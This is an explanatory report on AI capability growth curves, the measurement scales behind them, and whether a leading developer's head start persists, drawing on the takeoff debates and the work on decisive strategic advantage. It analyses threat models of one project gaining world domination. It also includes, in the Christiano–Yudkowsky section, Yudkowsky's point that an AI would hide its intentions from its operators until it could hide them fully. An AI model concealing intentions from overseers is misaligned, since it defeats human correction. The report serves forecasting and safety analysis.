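# The shape of AI capability growth and the first mover's lead

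## Capability scales, growth curves and what counts as a lead

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems grow more capable each year, and a few companies compete to have the most capable one. Forecasts of what follows depend heavily on the shape of this growth. Capability might rise exponentially, by a constant percentage each year, or it might level off at a ceiling. It might also rise exponentially for a time and then logarithmically, so that it keeps rising indefinitely but by less each year. In that case, would the first developer to lead stay ahead?

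The research organisation RAND describes two opposing views on whether an early lead would last in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. On one view, rivals invest, imitate and reallocate resources, so the early advantage erodes and only the speed is in doubt. On the other, AGI may differ enough from earlier technologies that a leader could entrench its position permanently. RAND adds that both sides often argue from intuition and have no shared way to tell a temporary gain from a self-reinforcing one.

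Some of the disagreement is about what words mean. Whether growth is "exponential" depends on the scale, and AI capability can be measured on several. "Ahead" can mean by months, by points or by a multiple, and a lead can grow by one measure while shrinking by another.

### The curves

Let C(t) stand for capability at time t, in years, and C₀ for capability at the start. The other letters are constants.

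| Growth | Formula | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | C(t) = C₀ + at | Adds the same amount every year |
| Exponential | C(t) = C₀·e^(gt) | Adds the same percentage every year; doubles every (ln 2)/g years |
| Logarithmic | C(t) = C₀ + b·ln(1 + kt) | Never stops, but adds less each year |
| Logistic | C(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | Starts almost exponentially, rises fastest at t = m, then flattens towards the ceiling K |
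| Hyperbolic | C(t) = A / (T − t) | Each doubling takes half as long as the one before; the formula reaches infinity at date T |

Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the level, so the more capable the system, the faster it improves. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on development beyond human-level AI, gives the usual reason for expecting something like this: AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Genewein and colleagues also expect frictions in any finite system to slow growth well before date T, making the curve S-shaped.

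The curve at issue here joins two of the rows:

C(t) = C₀·e^(gt), up to the date t*

C(t) = C*·[1 + ln(1 + g(t − t*))], after t*

C* is the level at t*. Both formulas give C* at that date, because the logarithm is ln 1, which is zero. The exponential's slope at t* is gC*, and the second formula's slope, gC*/(1 + g(t − t*)), is also gC* at that date. Someone who watched only the level and the current speed would therefore notice no change at t*. The acceleration does change, from +g²C* to −g²C*. Such an abrupt reversal is a simplification, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

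Suppose a capability doubles every year and stands at 100 when the change comes. If it kept doubling, it would reach 200 after one year and 102,400 after ten. On the joined curve, it reaches 153 after one year and 307 after ten. It passes 200 after about 2.5 years, 300 after about 9 and 400 after about 27.5, and each further hundred takes about 2.7 times as long as the previous one.

A logistic curve differs from the joined curve both before and after the bend. Its inflection point is always at half its ceiling, so a logistic curve that bends at 100 can never reach 200, which the joined curve passes in its third year. Its slowdown can also be detected earlier, because its percentage growth rate, r(1 − C/K), shrinks from the start, whereas the joined curve keeps its full rate until t*. Anyone who says that AI progress "will flatten" ought to say which curve they mean, because only the logistic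 curve has a ceiling.

"Logarithmic" can also describe how capability depends on resources rather than on time, and the two uses are easy to confuse. If capability depends on the logarithm of the resources X that go into it, C = a + b·ln X, returns to resources diminish steeply. But if X itself grows exponentially, as X₀·e^(ht), then C = a + b·ln X₀ + bht, which is a straight line in time. Capability grows logarithmically *in time* only once resources stop multiplying and rise by, say, a constant amount each year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows about tenfold a year, and they leave open whether this makes capability grow linearly, exponentially or somewhere in between.

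### What the scales measure

Researchers usually test AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, mostly scored as percentages. Each benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty, so early systems score near zero and later ones near 100. At either end, the benchmark doesn't distinguish better systems from worse ones.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, gets around this by combining many benchmarks into a single score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out its statistical basis in one equation:

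score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores on that benchmark respond to capability, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A single fit covers 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so two models that never took the same test can still be compared if a chain of other models and tests links them. The fit does not use release dates, so the shape of the scores over time does not come from an assumption about time.

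The resulting numbers have no natural zero or unit. The predictions stay the same if you add a constant to every C and D, or if you multiply every C and D by a positive constant and divide α by it. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, a score of 130 and GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, a score of 150. The scale has no maximum. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so GPT-5 is 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not "15% more capable". Epoch AI intends a ten-point step to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This is also partly a convention, because the spacing depends on the choice of the logistic function. Another rising function could keep the models in much the same order but space them differently.

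METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI capability by how long tasks take humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines a model's time horizon as the human working time of the tasks it solves with a given probability, usually 50%. METR's current suite has 228 tasks, broadly from software engineering. Engineers make timed attempts at each task, typically about four, and METR averages the times of the successful ones. For the 29% of tasks where such timings were missing or unreliable, it uses an expert's value instead. Each model then attempts the same tasks repeatedly, and METR fits a logistic curve of its chance of success against task length, as described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon, which is shorter, is the length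 at which it crosses 80%. GPT-4's 50% horizon is about four minutes of human working time, regardless of how long the model itself takes.

Unlike the ECI, the time horizon has a real zero, so ratios are meaningful. A two-hour horizon is twice as long as a one-hour horizon, but it may not represent twice the capability. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated from data how difficulty for AI rises with human time, they found the relation nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear in the logarithm of time elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

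### One set of models, three shapes

The two scales are closely related. Ho and colleagues fitted the time horizon as an exponential function of their capability score, horizon = exp(3.69·C − 4.58), with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it put the relation at roughly five points on the published index per doubling of the horizon. Anthropic computes an internal version of the index with additional benchmarks of its own. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports a tighter fit of the same form for that version, with an R² above 0.99, using values read off a published chart.

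The table shows hypothetical models that start with a horizon of ten minutes and gain exactly five ECI points every year. The last column gives their expected score on an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.3 per point.

| Year | ECI | 50% time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 10 minutes | 5% |
| 1 | 135 | 20 minutes | 18% |
| 2 | 140 | 40 minutes | 50% |
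| 3 | 145 | 80 minutes | 82% |
| 4 | 150 | 160 minutes | 95% |
| 5 | 155 | 320 minutes | 99% |

Every column covers the same models, but their progress is linear when measured on the ECI, exponential when measured by time horizon and S-shaped when measured in per cent.

People draw strong conclusions from single columns like this. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes a doubling every seven months to mean that AI systems become "over three times more capable each year", and extrapolates to systems 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030. The arithmetic is sound for a quantity that doubles every seven months. On the ECI, though, each doubling corresponds to five points, so the same progress is a steady gain of eight to nine points a year, and "5,000 times as capable" has no meaning on that scale.

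The opposite mistake is to take a flattening percentage as evidence that AI itself is improving more slowly. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* makes this mistake while objecting to exponential curves that Ethan Mollick, a professor of management at the Wharton School, drew through four sets of benchmark scores. One of the curves was due to pass 100% within weeks. The objection to the curves is correct, since a percentage cannot exceed 100 and so no exponential can describe it for long. But a benchmark score can flatten while AI keeps improving at the same pace. In the table, the score gains 32 points in the third year and 4 in the fifth, while the models improve at an unchanged pace on the ECI.

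Converting from one scale to another can also hide a slowdown. Suppose the ECI grows logarithmically, as E₀ + 15·ln(1 + t), with t in years. It gains 10.4 points in the first year, 6.1 in the second and 4.3 in the third. If the horizon starts at one hour and doubles with every five ECI points, it reaches 4.2, 9.8 and 17.9 hours at the end of those years, gaining more hours each year than the year before. Two observers of the same models could therefore correctly report logarithmic growth in the ECI and accelerating growth in the horizon.

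The word "exponential" needs the same care in technical work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits, among other curves, an exponential to the *logarithm* of the time horizon. Under that fit, the horizon in hours grows double-exponentially, meaning that its doubling time keeps shrinking.

A claim that capability growth is exponential or logarithmic is incomplete unless it specifies the scale. The shape is still not arbitrary, since the curve would be flat on every scale if models stopped improving altogether.

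### Proposals that growth will slow

The idea that AI could grow hyperbolically by improving itself predates the data on AI growth. Genewein and colleagues trace it to Solomonoff's 1985 essay *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, which set out a series of milestones, among them self-improving AI. Early arguments for a slowdown mostly concerned technology as a whole. The physicist Theodore Modis plotted "canonical milestones" in the history of the universe, drawn from thirteen sources, and fitted a logistic curve to them. *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* recounts that his 2002 analysis put the apex at around 1990, which would place the whole rise of modern AI on the slowing side of the curve. The result depends heavily on which events count as milestones.

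Modis later argued that growth which looks exponential at first repeatedly turns out to be an S-curve. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010) used this argument against the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecasts of a technological singularity. Logistic growth is also among the types of singularity in *models of singularity extended abstract* (2011), where the "singularity" is the inflection point, a historically brief passage from a pre-technological state to a maximally advanced one.

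*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes a sigmoid, or S-curve, in place of METR's exponential. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* quotes the general idea as a slogan, "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids", and grants that it is technically true. But the slogan is too general to forecast from, because it doesn't specify when growth will slow or at what level it will plateau.

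These proposals all end in a plateau. A different hypothesis is that growth is exponential at first and then logarithmic, with no ceiling. The earliest clear statement of this hypothesis for AI has not been traced.

### Three kinds of lead

A lead in time is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. A lead in level is the difference or ratio between their levels on the same day. Suppose the leader's time horizon is 10 hours and the follower's is 5. Twelve months later, the follower reaches 10 hours and the leader 18. The follower reaches 18 hours after another twelve months.

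| | Today | Twelve months later |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's horizon | 10 hours | 18 hours |
| Follower's horizon | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| Lead in time | 12 months | 12 months |
| Lead as a difference | 5 hours | 8 hours |
| Lead as a ratio | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Over the year, the leader stayed the same amount of time ahead, but its lead grew as a difference in hours and shrank as a ratio. At five ECI points per doubling, the leader was 5 points ahead at the start and 4.2 points ahead a year later, so the difference narrowed on the index even though it widened in hours.

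*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* has a useful analogy for how the size of a lead depends on the way it is measured. (DSA is decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination.) Two identical cars accelerate up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

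Of the three measures, only the lead in time stays the same when the capability scale changes. The follower reaches the leader's present level on the same day whether one measures that level in hours, in ECI points or, short of saturation, in per cent. But nobody can observe this lead until the follower has caught up. A common substitute is the time since the leader passed the follower's present level. The two are equal when both developers follow the same path at the same pace, and differ when the follower is faster or slower than the leader was.

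A lead measured in months also doesn't show how far apart two systems are in capability. A twelve-month lead means a larger capability gap where the growth curve is steeper. When the stronger system can defeat the weaker one directly, as in attacking and defending computer networks, the capability gap at the time matters more than the lead in months.

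## What a head start is worth under each curve

Take two developers that improve along the same path, with the follower a fixed time τ behind. If L(t) is the leader's capability at time t, the follower's is L(t − τ). The follower reaches every level exactly τ after the leader did, so the lead in time is always τ, whatever the curve, as long as it keeps rising. The shape of the curve affects only the lead in level. (Except where a named work supplies them, the calculations below are original arithmetic on invented numbers. They show what follows from certain assumptions and measure nothing.)

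| Growth | Lead as a difference | Lead as a ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Constant, at aτ | Shrinks towards 1 |
| Exponential | Grows as fast as capability itself | Constant, at e^(gτ) |
| Logarithmic | Shrinks towards zero, roughly as bτ/t | Shrinks towards 1 |
| Logistic | Grows until the middle of the rise, then shrinks towards zero | Shrinks towards 1 |
| Hyperbolic | Grows without bound | Grows without bound |

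Of the curves here, only hyperbolic growth makes the leader's capability an ever larger multiple of the follower's while the time lag between them stays the same. Suppose the formula for the leader's capability reaches infinity in five years and the follower's does so six months later. The leader is 10% more capable than the follower today, twice as capable six months before its own date, and six times as capable five weeks before it. Any friction that flattens the curve before that date also limits the multiple.

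A flattening curve narrows the lead in level, but it can't put the follower ahead, because a rising curve never crosses a delayed copy of itself. To overtake, the follower has to move along the curve faster than the leader or find a different curve. If it moves q times as fast, it makes up a lag of τ in a time of τ/(q − 1), which is also the same for every curve. A follower that is 25% faster therefore makes up a six-month lag in 24 months.

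### When exponential growth turns logarithmic

In this example of the joined curve, the leader's capability starts at 1 and doubles every four months until month 24, when it reaches 64 and growth turns logarithmic. The follower is six months behind on the same curve, so its growth turns logarithmic at 64 in month 30.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 64.0 | 22.6 | 41.4 | 2.83 |
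| 30 | 109.6 | 64.0 | 45.6 | 1.71 |
| 36 | 136.0 | 109.6 | 26.4 | 1.24 |
| 48 | 169.0 | 154.6 | 14.4 | 1.09 |
| 60 | 190.7 | 180.8 | 9.9 | 1.05 |

The ratio starts to fall as soon as the leader's growth slows, but the difference keeps widening for about three more months, to about 53 in month 27. This is because the follower is still so early in its exponential growth that it adds less per month than the leader does. After that, the follower gains more each month and the difference shrinks. By month 48 the leader is only 9% ahead, but the follower still needs six months to reach the leader's current level.

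Most of the early lead in level disappears within a year of the turn, even if the follower only stays on the path. Whether the leader has lost anything depends on what the lead was for. A customer choosing between systems at 169 and 155 may not care much about the difference, but someone who needs a system at 169 has to wait.

A follower does much better if its own curve doesn't flatten. If the leader's method hits diminishing returns at 64 and the follower has a different method that keeps doubling every four months, the follower passes the leader just after month 34, ten months after the leader's curve starts to flatten. Flattening helps the follower overtake in this case, but only because the leader's curve flattens and the follower's doesn't.

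### Turning at a level or at a date

So far we have assumed that each developer slows on reaching a certain level. This is natural if the limit is in the technology, for instance if the easy improvements run out at 64. But growth may also slow because money, electricity or chips run short, which would affect all developers at about the same date, however capable their systems were.

Suppose both developers turn logarithmic in month 24, the leader at 64 and the follower at 22.6, and each then follows the joined curve's second formula from its own level. The ratio between them stays at 2.83 permanently, and the follower reaches 64 in about month 54 instead of month 30. The leader's proportional lead can therefore either last or shrink, even when growth up to month 24 and the leader's curve afterwards are the same.

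Suppose capability depends on the logarithm of compute, and each developer's compute grows fivefold a year. The follower is six months behind, so the leader has √5, or about 2.2, times as much compute. Then, on a single date, growth in compute becomes linear for both. From then on, each developer adds a constant amount per year, at the rate it had just reached, which is proportional to the compute it had then. On the scale used below, capability rises by 10 points a year before that date, and the leader is at 100 when the change happens.

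| Years after the turn | Leader | Follower | Lead in level | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 5 points | 9 months |
| 1 | 106.0 | 101.0 | 5 points | 24 months |
| 2 | 108.9 | 103.9 | 5 points | 39 months |
| 3 | 111.0 | 106.0 | 5 points | 54 months |

Because both developers multiply their compute by the same factor each year, the ratio between them stays constant, and so does the difference on a logarithmic scale. But five points, which took six months to gain before the slowdown, take longer and longer after it. When the slowdown begins, a follower at 95 needs nine months to reach 100. One year later, the lead in time is two years, and each further year adds about 15 months.

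An observer could easily miss this by relying on the usual substitute, the time since the leader passed the follower's present level. One year after the turn, that figure is only about 11 months. It covers the fast part of the curve, while the follower has the slow part ahead.

The result also depends on both developers increasing their compute by the same proportion. If they instead added the same amount each year, say because a supplier rationed chips equally, the follower would be only four months behind at the turn and would stay that far behind. The five-point gap would shrink to 1.5 points within a year. The effect of a slowdown on the leader therefore depends on how the scarce input is divided, which the capability curve does not show.

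### When the follower learns from the leader

Followers don't have to rediscover everything. Papers, departing employees and the leader's own products all carry knowledge to them, and such spillovers tend to help most when there is most to copy. A simple way to represent this is to let G stand for the gap in points on an index, v_L and v_F for the speeds at which leader and follower progress by their own work, and s for the strength of the spillover:

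dG/dt = (v_L − v_F) − sG

The first term widens the gap if the leader's own work goes faster. The second term closes a fixed fraction of the gap per unit of time. Suppose the leader gains 10 points a year, the gap is 5 points, and s is 1 per year.

If the follower's own work is as fast as the leader's, the gap halves about every eight months. It falls to a quarter of a point after three years but never reaches zero. If the follower's own work adds only 8 points a year, the gap settles at (10 − 8)/1 = 2 points, a lead of 2.4 months. The follower overtakes only if its own work is faster than the leader's. At 12 points a year, it passes the leader after 15 months, compared with 30 without spillover. Its lead then stays limited because the former leader can now copy it, and settles at about 2 points if spillovers are equally strong in that direction.

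Spillover therefore closes the whole gap in the long run if the follower's own work at least matches the leader's. To overtake, the follower needs something more, such as better researchers, more compute or a better method, because once the two are level there's nothing left to copy. This is a crude simplification, since two developers at the same level may know different things, and a secretive follower could keep learning from an open leader after catching up. In the model, that corresponds to a higher v_F.

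Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, builds a larger model of the same type, with two competing economies in place of two developers. This is the RAND report behind the opposing views on early leads in AGI. Its equation for the technology gap, once an initial head start has faded, has two terms:

rate of change of the technology gap = λₓ · (technology gap) + β · (deployment gap)

When λₓ is negative, it plays the role of −s. A value of −0.14 per year means that the gap would halve in about five years if nothing else acted on it. When λₓ is positive, better technology helps its owner improve it further, so a larger gap grows faster. The deployment gap, the difference in how widely the two economies use AI, has its own decay rate, λ_z, and grows with the technology gap at a rate ρ. Wide use generates experience, which improves the technology at a rate β.

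If hardware is plentiful and both decay rates are negative, a lead dies out when λₓλ_z is greater than βρ and grows when it is smaller. In Sytsma's "scaling wall" case, both decay rates are −0.25 and the feedbacks are weak, with β at 0.05 and ρ at 0.1. λₓλ_z is therefore 0.0625 and βρ is 0.005, so the economies return to parity. In another case, the decay is almost as fast, at −0.2, but β and ρ are both 0.9. λₓλ_z is then 0.04 and βρ is 0.81, so the leader pulls away even though its technology leaks quickly and never improves itself.

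In the model, a longer head start makes a runaway lead bigger but hardly affects the chance that the lead dies out. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulated contests with initial advantages lasting 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Where capital adjusts quickly, the lead died out in 20.4% of contests with a 3-month advantage and 21.6% with a 24-month one. The share of contests in which the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years rose from 45.8% to 62.0%.

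These percentages are not real-world probabilities. The simulations draw λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so the draw alone makes technology self-reinforcing in about five contests in eight, and 96% of the hundredfold gaps come from that group. The upper limit of 0.50 assumes, among other things, that only the leader automates its AI research and that it keeps a quarter of the resulting speed-up to itself. At the fastest decay in the range, a technology gap takes 2.3 years to halve. That rate is based on how quickly research capital in general becomes obsolete, and copying between AI companies could be much quicker. Sytsma also notes that if catch-up grew stronger as the gap widened, the model's unbounded gaps would become very large but finite. The threshold between fading and runaway leads is more useful than these percentages because it doesn't depend on how many simulated contests fall on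 either side.

### Outgrowing everyone else

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies hyperbolic growth to whole economies. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, one that starts at eight times the size of the other stays eight times its size. But if AGI can do the work of people, an economy can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output. The essay models this as Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is initial output and k is a constant. Two countries that start at different sizes then follow the same hyperbolic curve, but the larger one is ahead in time, and its share of world output tends towards 100%.

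This would happen only between self-contained economies, and the essay gives several reasons why they might not be, starting with trade. The United States has about a quarter of world output. If the rest of the world traded freely among itself, it would be the larger economy and would outgrow the United States. So a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest without trading with them. Forethought considers this plausible for a leader in AI, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would put the United States at about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

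Forethought finds spillover the most convincing objection. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. A leader in AI that wanted to outgrow the world would have to stop other countries from doing the same with its technology. That would mean preventing its own companies from making profitable sales abroad, keeping out spies and stopping anyone from reverse-engineering its exported robots. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow everyone else, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to block the spread of its technology.

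One reply to the version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong disputes that the effort would need to be so large, on the grounds that leaking and spying happen at an ordinary human pace. If China were progressing at 100 times the normal speed, its ideas would not also reach the United States 100 times faster. The spillover equation partly supports this. If both countries' own speeds rise a hundredfold and s stays the same, the gap between their levels settles at 100 times its former size. But s might not stay the same, because AI systems that speed up research could also speed up the work of understanding and copying a rival's product.

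### A fast takeoff and a fixed lag

At the extreme, a head start could give the leading project a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to make world domination possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, compares the length of the takeoff, the time AI takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond it, with the lag between the leading project and the next. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks and the lag is several months, the leader will finish before any other project starts. If the takeoff lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and none need ever be far ahead. If it lasts somewhere in between, either outcome is possible.

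The logistic curve makes it possible to put numbers on this. Let the takeoff be the time D in which capability rises from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. The largest difference that ever opens up between two developers on this curve, as a fraction of the ceiling, is (9^(τ/D) − 1)/(9^(τ/D) + 1). For a lag of six months:

| Length of takeoff | Largest lead, as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 11% |
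| 2 years | 27% |
| 1 year | 50% |
| 6 months | 80% |
| 1 month | Almost 100% |

The calculation supports Bostrom's comparison, since the ratio of lag to takeoff time determines the size of the lead. But the lead is temporary even in the most extreme row. With a one-month takeoff, the leader is nearly alone at the ceiling for about five months, and then the follower goes through its own takeoff and draws nearly level. To make this advantage last, the leader has to use those months to stop the follower or to gain something the follower can't later match. A decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense is the ability to do this, whether or not the leader would try.

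### A slow takeoff and a hoarded lead

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues against the conclusion many people drew from this, that a slow takeoff rules out domination by one project. Kokotajlo, a forecaster, put the chance that a single project could gain such an advantage at 30% or more even in a slow takeoff. His premise, which he had heard from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects gradual change, was that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster.

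The argument starts from military history, where a 30-year lead has probably been enough to conquer the world since the Industrial Revolution. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Kokotajlo guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have stood about 400 Elo points above the entire world of 1910. In chess, a 400-point Elo advantage means winning about 90% of the time. No country ever got 30 years ahead of its rivals, but if progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is 3 to 0.3 years, and technology projects do sometimes get that far ahead.

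Kokotajlo uses a toy model to show how one project could extend its lead without out-innovating the rest of the world combined, in answer to the common objection that it would have to and couldn't. Each project produces innovations and either publishes or hoards them, and each can use its own hoard plus everything public. The project with the largest hoard then has the most innovations available, even if the others together produce far more, because they can't use one another's secrets. It also adds to its hoard slightly faster, so its lead grows.

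This only works if the leader can keep its research secret. Kokotajlo expects leaks and spying to become only a little more frequent while research speeds up enormously, because people and institutions will still be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its bomb. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but a whole economy leaks more than one company does. The leader also wouldn't have to sell its innovations to survive, since AI companies already run for years on investors' money. Rivals could pool their research to compete with it, but Kokotajlo thinks this would be harder than a trade embargo, and that a coalition that succeeded would in effect be another project that could get ahead.

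The military comparisons are guesses by someone who says he is no historian, and they concern states with armies, while the likely leader in AI is a company. The arithmetic also has a problem. The essay's closing scenario narrows the leader's advantage to six months and equates this with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But under the essay's premise of 10 to 100 times the speed, six months equals 5 to 50 years, and the lower part of that range falls short of the 30 years that the argument requires.

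### The flaw in the argument

Kokotajlo found a more serious problem when he tried to write an improved version. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdraws the original essay's central step, which treated a lead in hoarded ideas as the same thing as a lead in clock time. If the whole field innovates ten times faster, a three-year lead requires ten times as many hoarded ideas as before.

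Public research acts like a strong wind pushing both cars on the ramp. Suppose the leading project discovers only 10% of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90% from public research. Then nine tenths of its acceleration comes from the wind, which pushes the follower just as hard. The distance between the cars grows slightly, but the lead in seconds shrinks sharply. The review compares keeping a three-year lead through a slow takeoff to turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the 20th century.

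The spillover equation shows what must be true for the original argument to hold. In the case above, the leader's own work brings 10 points a year, the follower's brings 8, and the gap settles at 2 points. Now suppose the leader's progress becomes ten times faster.

| What speeds up | Lead in level | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 points | 2.4 months |
| Both developers' own work, tenfold | 20 points | 2.4 months |
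| Both developers' own work and the spillover, tenfold | 2 points | 1 week |
| Only public research, which adds 90 points a year to each | 2 points | 1 week |

The 2019 argument is correct in the second row, where the lead stays at 2.4 months after the acceleration and those months contain ten times as much progress. In the last row, the wind, the leader is still only two points ahead after the acceleration. The third row gives the same result because leaks have sped up as much as research.

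A commenter on the review asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than on clock time. Kokotajlo conceded that it might and called his own model "a bit janky". If dominance depends on a fixed lead in ideas, the clock-time lead it requires shrinks as progress accelerates. In the windy case, the leader's actual clock-time lead shrinks by the same factor, so acceleration alone doesn't change the likelihood of a decisive advantage. A decisive advantage would become more likely if the leader's own research sped up more than its rivals' research and the leaks did.

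Kokotajlo's revised position is close to this. He sees a strong automatic force against a decisive advantage to the extent that many projects contribute to progress. Factors that favor one, such as attracting talent and investment or lobbying for rules that burden competitors, would have to be very strong to overcome that force, though they might be. He thinks it would probably be enough for one corporation to be doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. In a reply to another commenter, he adds that leaks probably won't speed up as much as research, which moves the world some way towards the second row, and that a decisive advantage is "probably" more likely this time than in earlier periods. The original conclusion therefore partly survives, but for different reasons.

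The value of a lead also depends on who holds it. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war with ease, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerates. Christiano doubts that smaller entities such as companies could do the same. Kokotajlo answers that a company needn't fight a government if it can gain control of one, for example by lobbying with the help of advanced AI. We can't judge that claim from a growth curve, because it is about politics.

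### Christiano's case for gradual change

Christiano argues more broadly in a 2018 essay that nobody will develop very powerful AI in a world that is otherwise unprepared. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, responds to the essay passage by passage in a published debate with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At 3% annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would mean faster growth than the world as a whole has ever seen.

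The argument is that before anyone builds an extremely intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that already has almost as large an effect on growth and military power. The leader's rivals will therefore also be strong by the time it gets there, and its latest system will be a modest improvement on theirs. Chimpanzees are the most obvious counterexample, since they are close to humans in design but have far less than a tenth of their impact. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will select AI for it, and technology tends to improve steadily on the measures that people are trying to improve.

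Yudkowsky accepts that there will always be a precursor but denies that it has to matter. A system with 95% of the technology need not have 95% of the impact, or even 10%. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added little that was new to earlier AI, but its playing strength broke the existing trend. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became critical, the pile was almost critical and produced hardly any power. Some thresholds concern incentives. An AI that could hide only 95% of its intentions from its operators would wait to act until it could hide all of them. Yudkowsky also thinks regulation will keep early systems from transforming the economy, so output will stay near its usual trend until a sudden end. He objects that Christiano, in discussing chimpanzees, gives a reason why AI *might* develop differently from brains and then treats smooth progress as the default.

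Neither side offers measurements of how capability relates to impact, and each relies on cases that suit it. Christiano is also less confident in his position than the argument suggests. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

The two positions imply different values for the same head start. Consider two economies on the same path, six months apart. If output doubles every four years, the leader is 9% larger. If it doubles every year, the leader is 41% larger, and if it doubles every month, 64 times as large. A long gradual phase therefore keeps rivals close while it lasts, but they may not stay close afterwards, and under Christiano's definition the one-year doubling is expected to follow.

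If Yudkowsky is right about thresholds, comparing the leader's and follower's levels is irrelevant. Suppose an ability, such as defeating every defence of a computer network, appears only above a certain level of capability. The leader alone has that ability until the follower reaches the same level, so the period equals the lead in time at that level. On the joined curve this is six months, whether the threshold lies on the steep part or far out on the flat part, where the leader is only a few per cent ahead. If growth instead slows for everyone on the same date, the further the threshold lies beyond the slowdown, the longer the period.

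## Growth models in which AI speeds up AI research

So far this report has assumed the shape of the growth curve. Several economists and AI researchers instead derive it from how research works, with AI systems doing a growing share of that research. Their models describe a single developer, or treat the whole field as one, so they address the shape of the curve but not which developer leads.

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it need not, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. The outcome depends on whether the machines' growing ability to design better machines outweighs any added difficulty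 in finding improvements.

### The research-feedback equation

Most of the models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of AI software, meaning algorithms, training data and everything else apart from the chips. A simple measure is how many copies of an AI researcher a fixed stock of chips can run. L is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles what they achieve. β is positive, because ideas get harder to find.

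Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate:

g = δ · L^λ / A^β

If the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows as A rises. To keep growth exponential, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, so each doubling of effort produces λ/β doublings of software. This ratio is the returns parameter, r. It is usually defined as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input (all the work done so far) doubles. The two definitions agree under steady growth.

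Now let AI do all the research. Better software lets the same chips run more researchers, so effort becomes L = C·A, where C is compute. If compute is constant, the growth rate is

g = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

When r is below 1, λ is smaller than β and the growth rate falls as software improves. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, the growth rate rises as software improves, and the formula gives hyperbolic growth.

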